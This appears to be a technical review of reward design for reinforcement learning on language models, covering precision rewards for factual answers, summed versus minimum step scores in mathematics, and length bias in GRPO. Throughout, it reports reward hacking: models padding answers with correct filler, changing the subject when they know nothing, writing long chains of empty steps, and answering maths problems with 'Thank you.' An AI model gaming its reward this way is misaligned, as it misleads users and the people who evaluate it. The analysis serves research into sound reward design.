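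The new answers contained a quarter fewer supported claims, but GPT-4o still preferred them to the original model's answers 51.0% of the time. A win rate near 50% is therefore weak evidence that an answer is still complete.

The researchers then trained this fine-tuned model with DPO as a second baseline. Precise answers tend to be shorter, so they matched the pairs for length to avoid teaching the model to be brief. Precision reached 67.8% and supported claims recovered to 25.7, but the win rate dropped to 37.8% because the judge found the answers much less useful.

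The main experiment used GRPO, again starting from the fine-tuned model, and varied the terms of the reward. The claim counts are averages per answer.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
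| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision-only result is puzzling because Chen and colleagues warn that a precision reward teaches a model to give shorter and less detailed answers, yet this run raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. Total claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but only because unsupported claims fell by more than half. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded accuracy only if every claim was supported, and one model's biographies shrank from 16.6 claims to 5.2.

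### How the extra 1 changes the incentive

The 1 in the denominator is part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it has the same effect as adding one incorrect claim to every answer. This lowers the reward most for short answers. If every claim is correct, the reward is 0.5 for an answer with one claim, 0.83 for five claims and 0.98 for fifty.

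For the six claims about Mary Anning, added from the most to the least likely, the expected rewards are:

| Number of claims | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | **0.950** | 0.925 | 0.883 | 0.813 | 0.730 | 0.642 |
| Smoothed precision | 0.475 | 0.617 | **0.6625** | 0.650 | 0.608 | 0.550 |

The best answer now has three claims instead of one. In general, if the $n$ claims in an answer have an expected total of $P$, adding a claim with probability $p$ raises the smoothed reward when

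$$\frac{P + p}{n + 2} > \frac{P}{n+1}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{P}{n+1}$$

The threshold for including another claim is therefore the current reward, which is always below the current average. Once the answer includes the occupation, at 0.95, the threshold for a second claim is only 0.475. After three claims it is 0.6625, so the year of death, at 0.6, and the plesiosaur, at 0.4, stay out.

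With a larger constant in the denominator, the best answer would have more claims: five if the constant were 5 instead of 1. When the constant is very large, the denominator is nearly the same for every answer, so the rule ranks answers almost as the plain sum does. The constant therefore determines how close the reward is to an average or a sum.

However, a constant of 1 has little effect at the answer lengths in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The original Llama's typical answer, with 23.5 supported claims out of 45.6, has an average of 0.515 and a smoothed precision of 0.504, so smoothing lowers the threshold by about 0.01. Smoothing can explain why one-claim answers were unattractive, but not why long answers gained supported claims.

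Dilution is a better explanation of the growth. Writing $r$ for the smoothed precision, we can compare the two ways of improving an answer:

$$\text{adding a supported claim: } \frac{1-r}{T+2} \qquad\qquad \text{removing an unsupported one: } \frac{r}{T}$$

For the original Llama's typical answer, adding a supported claim raises the reward by 0.010, almost as much as the 0.011 gained by removing an unsupported one. Padding may also be easier, because the model doesn't have to identify which of its claims are wrong. By the end of the precision-only run, the gains are 0.006 for adding and 0.018 for removing. The incentive to pad weakens as answers become more accurate, but it remains as long as they contain any errors.

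The model's starting point also matters. It averaged 17.5 supported claims per answer before GRPO, and GRPO compared only four sampled answers to each question, so training may rarely have sampled a one-claim answer to reinforce.

### What the other terms did

The precision-only run's win rate of 43.5% suggests that some of the added claims were filler, and Chen and colleagues interpret it that way. The Leon Wildes answer shows why filler raises the reward. A model that knows only that Wildes was an immigration attorney can get a reward of at most 0.5 with that one claim. Adding twenty correct facts about immigration law raises the reward to 21/22, or about 0.95.

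When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for detail, the results came close to pure dilution. Supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3, while unsupported claims rose only from 10.1 to 10.5. Precision increased, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. They inspected the answers and found more statements that were general and correct but less relevant to the question, though they do not report how many.

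The size of this change is surprising, because the detail term is tiny with $\lambda = 0.01$. When an answer already has 30 supported claims, adding another raises the reward by about 0.0003 through the detail term and 0.006 through the precision term. Each row of the table gives a single result and doesn't show the spread across repeated runs, so chance may account for some of the difference.

The relevance term had the opposite effect. With $\mu = 0.1$, the win rate rose to 54.4%, and precision fell by only 1.6 points from the precision-only run. The term's influence depends on how much precision a change in the answer can gain, not on how close the total precision score is to 1. An answer with 30 supported and 10 unsupported claims would need about 25 more supported claims, and no more unsupported ones, to gain 0.1 in smoothed precision. If those additions made the judge stop preferring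 the answer, they would bring no net benefit.

The answers can still contain padding. Chen and colleagues reproduce an answer about New York's Bellevue Hospital from the model trained on precision and relevance. The original Llama's answer included an invented founder and a false number of emergency visits. The trained model left out both and added a correct street address. It also gave the address and the founding year twice each, which can raise the average if the extractor counts every mention.

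Combining all three terms brought back detail but also increased errors, as expected from the algebra. A typical answer from the precision-and-relevance run has an inclusion threshold of about 0.71. Adding the detail term with $\lambda = 0.01$ lowers the threshold only to 0.70, while $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers it to 0.63, so less certain claims become worth making. With the larger weight, supported claims rose to 44.2, but unsupported claims rose from 10.8 to 17.0 and the win rate fell below 50% again.

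All of these figures come from automatic scoring. Chen and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation, which makes it less likely that the policy merely learned the quirks of one verifier. They did not have people check the answers.

### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproduction of five factuality methods, including FLAME and Chen and colleagues' method (called FactGRPO in the reproduction). Of the other three, FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or not, while KnowRL and FAITH score short answers and give credit for declining to answer.

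Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each of the five methods in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce the results of any. They did reproduce FLAME's gain in precision, for example, but its helpfulness win rate against conventional training was 37.7%, compared with the 51.2% Lin and colleagues reported. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute their own reward models for FLAME's unreleased ones, which may explain part of the gap.

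They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and used VeriScore to test the resulting models on the same two sets of questions. One set asked for biographies, and the other, Alpaca-Fact, contained varied factual requests. The table gives the average number of supported claims out of all claims, then precision before and after a language model removed irrelevant claims from the supported count.

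| Model | Biographies: supported / all | Precision | Filtered | Alpaca-Fact: supported / all | Precision | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 12.0 / 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 19.9 / 29.4 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 10.6 / 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 18.2 / 26.6 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 / 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 18.1 / 28.1 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 / 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 20.8 / 33.1 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
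| FactGRPO | 10.1 / 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 17.6 / 25.4 | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 / 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.1 / 0.1 | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Before filtering, no method was significantly more precise than the untrained model on either set. FLAME and FactGRPO, the two methods with precision rewards, produced fewer supported claims than the untrained model, and their precision was almost the same.

Most of the detail lost in FactGRPO disappeared before reinforcement learning began. Fine-tuning on Chen and colleagues' selected answers cut the supported claims from 12.0 to 10.3 per biography and from 19.8 to 17.1 on Alpaca-Fact. Later training with the smoothed reward hardly changed either number. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop when they fine-tuned on the most precise of ten answers. Both results suggest that the omission arose at the stage that used plain precision.

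The reproduction provides much less evidence about what the smoothed reward does over a full training run. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward was 0.014 higher over the last 80 steps than over the first 80, so the policy had barely learned to raise its reward, and the run cannot show the reward's eventual effect.

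The comparison is also limited because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on a single base model. The evidence used to check the answers also affected the results more than the training method did. When they checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote long answers, and FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it.

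### Did training produce filler?

Chen and colleagues had inferred the presence of filler claims from the win rate. Amatya and colleagues measured filler directly and found at least one such claim in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. Biographies with more filler tended to earn a higher FactGRPO reward.

The highest-scoring examples resemble the Leon Wildes answer. In a run without the relevance term, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It answered that it had no information about him, then gave facts about what garden designers do, and its smoothed precision was 0.93. When the model did not recognise a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. In both cases, admitting ignorance without making any factual claims would have scored 0. The incentive to change the subject is therefore strongest when the model has no information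 about what it was asked.

These examples show that filler raises the reward, but not that training on the reward made filler more common. Among the models that wrote long answers, the share of biographies with filler ranged from 36% for FactGRPO to 46%. Filtering reduced FactGRPO's supported claims by 1.1 per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained Llama. On Alpaca-Fact, the reduction was 4.4, compared with 4.0. Most of this filler was evidently already present in the original model's answers.

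The filter probably also overestimates the amount of filler. When checked against labels on which two human annotators agreed, it was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Filtering lowers the precision of the models that write long answers by 4 to 15 points, and this drop is therefore an upper limit.

### The score of an empty answer

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies in the table, but its answers average only 0.4 supported claims. After its first training stage, the average biography was three words long, down from 274 for the untrained model. Amatya and colleagues attribute the short biographies mainly to FAITH's fine-tuning data, which consists of short answers to trivia-style questions. A precision reward did not cause the drop in length, but the result shows that precision alone can be very misleading when a model's answers have almost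 no content.

Amatya and colleagues gave a precision of zero to any answer with no checkable claims, which moved FAITH from first place to last on Alpaca-Fact. Most of FAITH's answers there had no such claims, so its average precision was 0.101. Without those answers, the average is 0.781, well above any other model's. The two averages imply that only about 13% of FAITH's answers made a checkable claim. If the others had counted as perfect, the average would have been 0.97.

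### Omission, dilution or correction?

We can use the published counts to roughly test where the gains in precision came from, by calculating what share of claims would have been supported if training had changed only the number of unsupported claims, or only the number of supported ones. The shares below pool all claims, so they differ from the averages per answer given earlier. Each row compares a model trained only on precision with the model before training, except the last, which compares two of Chen and colleagues' trained models.

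| Run | Before | After | Only unsupported changed | Only supported changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune, fine-tuned Llama-2, biographies | 67.5% | 87.5% | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| FactTune, Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 77.3% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 76.1% |
| FLAME, precision pairs only, biographies | 44.1% | 45.3% | 46.9% | 42.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, precision only | 51.5% | 74.8% | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, detail term added | 74.8% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

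In the first four rows, most or all of the gain comes from the fall in unsupported claims. The runs with FLAME and Llama-2-Chat support the omission prediction, since supported claims fell too, though only slightly. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning on the most precise answers supports it more strongly. FactTune's run on the fine-tuned Llama-2 fits neither prediction well, because its answers gained correct facts and lost incorrect ones, with no sign of irrelevant material. The model probably replaced some errors with facts it already knew.

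In the precision-only run by Chen and colleagues, most of the gain came from removing or replacing unsupported claims, and the lower win rate suggests that dilution added to it. The last row is the only one where the whole gain comes from extra supported claims, as dilution predicts. But the detail term also rewarded those claims, so the average was not the only incentive to add them.

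## What do rewards that add up scores do to answers?

A reward that adds up scores makes answers longer if an extra item usually scores above zero, and shorter if it usually scores below zero. Suppose a verifier grades each step of a solution from 0 to 1, and a typical step gets 0.7. A ten-step solution then gets 7 and a twenty-step solution gets 14. If the designer subtracts 0.8 from every step's score, the same solutions get −1 and −2, so the shorter one scores higher. If the reward averaged the scores instead, the two solutions would tie with or without the subtraction.

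For yes/no claims, a penalised sum rewards including a claim only if the model's probability that it is true exceeds $L/(1+L)$. The penalty does little to prevent filler, because the model can pick filler it is almost sure of. A filler claim with a probability of 0.99 raises the expected reward until $L$ reaches 99. At that penalty, the model would also leave out every useful claim it is less than 99% sure of. The length of an answer therefore depends on the score of the easiest item to add, which may be far from the average score. A sum over rubric criteria avoids this problem because the model can't add criteria.

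### Survival and termination bias

The problem predates language-model training. In robotics and games, a learner collects a reward at every time step until the episode ends, and nothing after that. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied learners that imitate an expert. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from the expert, and the learner's reward rises with $D$. One common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, while another, $\log D$, is never positive.

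The paper's smallest example has a start, a midpoint and a goal, which the expert visits in that order. A learner could instead step back from the midpoint to the start and then repeat the expert's route. With the never-negative formula and an ideal discriminator, the move to the midpoint earns 0.30, the move to the goal 0.48 and the move back about 0. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the expert's route is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06. The detour is worth more because it earns the midpoint reward twice.

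A robot can learn a skill from the sign of the reward alone. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed $D$ at 0.5, so that every move earned the same positive amount, and trained a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad pose. The robot had no information about the expert but reached about a third of the expert's score, because it earned more reward the longer it stayed upright. The never-negative formula failed completely on tasks in which a robot arm had to finish quickly, even with 600 demonstrations.

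*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) uses the terms survival bias for the tendency to keep going and early termination bias for the tendency to stop. One of its test environments has four doors. Opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one completes the task. A learner penalized at every step has a reason to open the nearest door, and learners with the never-positive reward settled on poor strategies in environments like this.

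Written answers resemble the four-door environment because a language model can stop after any sentence, whether or not it has answered the question. Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this problem by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, which earlier methods had implicitly set to zero. Jena and colleagues object that such a reward may not separate good endings from bad ones. A reward for text also needs a term that depends on how the answer ended, such as whether the final result is correct.

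### How summed step scores failed in mathematics

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) documents an early case of survival bias in a language model. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, to solve mathematics problems. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a predecessor of GRPO that can credit each part of an answer with the rewards that come after it. A correct final answer earned 5 points. Each step also earned a score of at most 1 from a process reward model, so five good steps were worth about as much as a correct answer.

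The researchers labelled the process reward model's training data automatically. Another model continued each partial solution eight times, and its last step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing to a sound solution can therefore still count as correct.

Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH test set. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When Gao and colleagues added the summed step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first of five planned passes through the data, and the solutions became much longer, with many more steps.

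In one solution, the trained model was asked for the tenth term of a sequence and wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96. Later steps were only single words or an emoji. The step rewards added up to 146.42, which takes more than 140 steps.

The process reward model gave the late steps low scores, from 0.12 to 0.20, but each step still raised the total because its score was above zero. Summing scores can therefore reward a model for writing bad steps even when the scorer ranks them below good ones.

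Gao and colleagues also tried standardising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done. This only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five, probably because standardising moves the average score to zero but leaves every above-average step with a positive score, so the model can still gain by repeating such steps.

Two other common remedies, subtracting a penalty for every step and dividing the total by the number of steps, failed a simpler test. The researchers took a correct solution and repeated its last sentence many times. With enough repetitions, the padded version received a higher reward than the original under either remedy. A penalty helps only if it exceeds the score of the repeated sentence. Dividing by the number of steps gives an average, and repeating a sentence that scores above that average raises it.

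Similar failures have appeared since. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards kept rising while accuracy fell during training with existing process reward models. The PURE method replaced the sum of step rewards with their minimum after summing made training collapse.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques of other models' answers. Its first reward measured how much of a human critique the model covered, and the model learned to write too many critiques. Coverage, like a plain sum, never falls when the model adds an item. The researchers then switched to a score that also counted precision. Late in training, the model raised that score by repeating identical critiques.

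### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, which a designer can use separately or together. Let $r_k$ be the score of step $k$ in a solution with $K$ steps. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$\text{Clip}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Delta pays the difference between a step's score and the next one's:

$$\text{Delta}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

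The last step gets nothing because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. Here is a made-up solution with four steps, the third of them doubtful, and a threshold of 0.85:

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 3.35 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| Total with two filler steps at 0.90 after step 2 | 5.15 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
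| Total with two nonsense steps at 0.20 after step 2 | 3.75 | −1.55 | 0.95 |

The plain sum rises in both padded versions. Under Clip, plausible filler earns nothing and nonsense costs 0.65 a step. Under Delta, the total stays at 0.95 because the intermediate scores cancel:

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + r_3 = r_1$$

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

Clip removes survival bias but leaves termination bias. No step can earn more than zero, so a blank solution would get the highest possible Clip total, and only the reward for a correct answer gives the model a reason to write anything. The model can also reduce its penalty by merging weak steps. Two steps that each score 0.60 get a total penalty of 0.50, while a single step that contains both and scores 0.60 gets a penalty of 0.25. Applied to factual claims, Clip would penalise a false statement about Mary Anning but give no credit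 for mentioning the plesiosaur.

Delta's step rewards add up to the first step's score, but later steps still count under PPO. PPO credits each step only with the rewards from that point on, and these add up to that step's own score. In the example, step 2 gets credit for 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, and step 3 gets 0.60. The model therefore still has a reason to make each step look sound, and to prefer a safe, empty step to a risky, useful one. It also has a small incentive to continue, because the final step gets no step score, while a non-final step in its place would. That bonus is at most 1, compared with 5 for a correct answer, and doesn't grow with the length of the solution. If a designer instead added the Delta rewards into one reward for the whole answer, as in the basic form of GRPO, only the first step's score would count.

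The table gives accuracy on MATH, first when the model always picks its most likely next word and then when it samples at random.

| Reward | Most likely | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With summed step scores, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

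Both repairs prevent the collapse, but the step scores then add little benefit beyond the reward for correct answers. Across six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using Clip and Delta together changed the first kind of accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with using that reward alone.

Zhang and colleagues designed a sum in which no step can earn a positive amount. Their model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ makes the first fatal mistake, and the step earns $\log(1-h_t)$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total is the logarithm of the chance that the whole solution is sound. The sum therefore ranks solutions as a product does. For example, two steps that each carry a 10% risk together earn $\log 0.9 + \log 0.9 = \log 0.81$.

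### How weights on segment scores changed length

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, applied a weighted sum to written answers. Their policy, the small model T5-large, answered questions using passages from Wikipedia. Three reward models scored each answer:

- **Relevance:** +1 or −1 for every sub-sentence, with weight $w_1 = 0.3$. A sub-sentence scored −1 if it was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
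- **Factuality:** +1 or −1 for every sentence, with weight $w_2 = 0.5$, depending on whether the passages supported it.
- **Completeness:** one score for the whole answer, with weight $w_3 = 0.3$.

The reward added all of these together:

$$R = w_1 \sum_{j} \text{rel}_j + w_2 \sum_{j} \text{fact}_j + w_3\, \text{comp}$$

A model can easily add a sentence copied from the passages. Suppose the sentence has two sub-sentences and the reward models judge it factual but irrelevant. Before any effect on completeness, it earns $0.5 - 2w_1$, which is positive when $w_1$ is below 0.25. Wu and colleagues varied $w_1$ while keeping the other weights fixed. In a separate experiment, they removed the relevance model.

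| Relevance weight | Reward for the copied sentence | Average length | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% |
| None | +0.5 | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% |

The last row comes from a different set of questions, on which the full reward gave an average length of 102. Lengths changed in the direction expected from the sign argument. Without the relevance model, answers came close to the limit of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers saw the policy copying large parts of the passages.

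The completeness score also favours longer answers, so the factuality sum is not the only possible cause of the length. Removing one reward model at a time helps to separate their effects. Average length fell from 102 to 94 without the completeness score, and to 78 without the factuality sum. Removing the factuality sum also led to more invented facts, because the policy answered directly and stopped consulting the passages.

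A year before Delta, Wu and colleagues used a telescoping reward in another experiment, on reducing toxic language. Each sentence was rewarded for lowering the toxicity score of the text so far, or penalized for raising it, by the amount of the change. These rewards add up to the overall change in toxicity from start to finish, however many sentences there are. After training, the most toxic of four sampled texts had an average toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 after training on a single score for the finished text.

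### Length in the training loss

Length can also affect training after the reward is final. GRPO computes one advantage for each answer and applies it to every token. In its original form, it then divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length, $|y_i|$. Leaving out the limits that GRPO places on large updates, each token gets the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a question, two right with a reward of 1 and two wrong with a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 400.

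| Method | Weight per token, 100-token answer | Weight per token, 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.0100 | −0.0025 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

Under GRPO, each token of the longer answer gets only a quarter of the penalty that each token of the shorter one gets, although both answers are equally wrong. Training therefore suppresses the habits behind short wrong answers more strongly than those behind long ones. When answers are right, each token of a short answer gets a larger boost, so training reinforces short answers more strongly. Dividing by answer length changes how strongly training reinforces or suppresses each token, but unlike averaging the scores, it never changes which answers count as better than the group's mean.

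Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. In practice, the loss can use a constant divisor instead, such as the maximum answer length, which is 1,000 tokens in the table. DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens in a group again count equally (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026).

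Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so scores for individual steps or claims could not have affected answer length. Answers grew longer at first under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but only GRPO's kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter than GRPO's.

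Hard problems take more words and produce more errors, so wrong answers can be longer even without the bias. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to school mathematics problems averaged 281 tokens before training and right ones 212. After 100 steps of GRPO, the wrong answers averaged 295 tokens and the right ones had not changed. This fits the prediction, but the increase is small and comes from only 100 problems. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using a simpler training method with a similar bias. Training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

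GRPO's division by answer length also appears in all five of the open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues examined, although the PPO formula doesn't include it. Wu and colleagues' loss divides by answer length too, so some of the changes in length in their experiments may have come from the loss and not from the summed scores.

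## What happens when the worst claim decides the reward?

When the lowest score alone sets the reward, adding padding or useful detail can't raise the reward, and if claims are scored yes/no, adding a doubtful one usually lowers the expected reward. Training should therefore shorten answers, perhaps until they are empty. Several runs fit that prediction. In one prominent experiment, however, training removed more than half of the claims in biographies but almost none of the correct ones.

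### Sum and minimum over the same step scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules by training models on mathematics problems. They scored each step with a process reward model and either added the scores or took the lowest. They borrowed the minimum from researchers who use these scorers to pick the best of many finished solutions, and who usually rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

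Their method, PURE, changes each step's return, which is the part of the reward that training credits to that step. Under a sum, the return is the step's own score plus all later ones. In PURE, if $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, because it helped lead there. Later steps get nothing.

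In practice, the researchers used a softened version that leaves the rest of the training code unchanged. It multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}} \cdot r_i$$

Lower scores get larger weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the lowest score gets all the weight. A very high $T$ weights every step equally, which turns the total into an average. PURE uses $T = 0.1$. Here are the returns for the four-step solution from the previous section, whose third step is doubtful:

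| Step | Score | Return, sum | Return, minimum | Return, softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.35 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.04 |

The first row also gives the total for the whole solution. Softening leaves a small incentive to pad, because adding twenty filler steps scored at 0.90 would raise the softened total from 0.64 to 0.76. The same steps would raise the sum from 3.35 to 21.35.

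Cheng and colleagues reproduce a solution from training that shows how summing step scores affects a model. It has three planning steps with high scores, then six solution steps, several of which are wrong and have negative scores. Under the sum, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps had negative returns, even those that scored well. The update therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely. Under the softened minimum with $T = 1$, all nine returns were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

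The researchers trained three base models on about 8,000 problems from the harder levels of the MATH dataset. Their scorer was trained on solutions whose steps people had marked as right or wrong. They compared three rewards: correct final answers only, step scores only, and step scores plus the correct-answer reward on a tenth of the problems.

With summed step scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, whether or not the reward also included some correct answers. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests.

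| Base model | Before training | Correct answers only | Minimum of step scores | Minimum plus 10% correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on the minimum score matched training on correct answers alone, and it reached the same accuracy on one of the tests in about 30% of the steps. Its lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is doubtful. The reported average is 49.3, but the five scores behind it average 48.3, the same as for correct answers alone. Most of the further rise to 53.3 comes from a single test of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. All of these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out anything that went wrong later.

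The evidence for $T = 0.1$ is weaker still. On Qwen2.5-7B, that setting averaged 45.6, against 42.8 for both 0.01 and 1. But the paper labels the 45.6 row as the mixed reward, although that row's scores are identical to those listed elsewhere for step scores alone. The three runs may therefore have used different rewards.

### Which failures came from the minimum?

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which models raised their step scores without solving problems, and each has a different cause.

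The first behavior, planning without solving, came from summing the scores. One model, asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, wrote seven steps about which identities to apply and never calculated anything.

In the second case, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step. The cause was one version of the baseline, the amount that training subtracts from a reward to judge whether an answer did better than expected. This version subtracted the average step reward of the other sampled solutions at every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.6. A three-step solution keeps 0.3 after the subtraction, while a twelve-step solution drops to −0.6. The scorer used blank lines to identify steps, so the model stopped writing them. The researchers avoided the problem with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps. Using the minimum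 did not cause the model to merge steps, but it did nothing to discourage it.

The third failure was the most common one when step scores were the only reward. Models answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, which scores each step using only that step and the text before it. A polite sentence contains no error, so it scores well even when nothing follows it.

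The scorer's blind spot explains why a polite sentence scores high, and the minimum helps explain why it beats a real solution. Suppose "Thank you." scores 0.98 and a sound solution has ten steps that each score 0.90. Under a sum, the solution beats "Thank you." with a score of 9, because each step adds to its total. Under the minimum, extra steps can't raise the score, so the solution gets 0.90 and loses to "Thank you."

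This kind of hacking began at step 270 of the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward from the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Reward hacking occurred in every run that used step scores alone. Using the minimum step score delayed it compared with using the sum, and adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept the run stable.

Even the mixed reward failed in one test, which doubled the step scores. A run on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at training step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Repeating a good step does not lower the minimum step score. Giving such solutions no credit for their correct answers did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

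### One verdict for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied the all-or-nothing idea to factual answers. A search finds passages related to the answer, and a verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against them without first extracting claims. The reward, called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This amounts to a minimum over claims in which a claim passes unless the evidence contradicts it.

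They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on questions that real users had asked chatbots. For comparison, they trained the same models with a continuous reward, the share of claims that VeriScore counts as supported. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness by having a language model compare answers with those of a reference system.

| Measure | Before | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
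|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Wrong claims, other long answers | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

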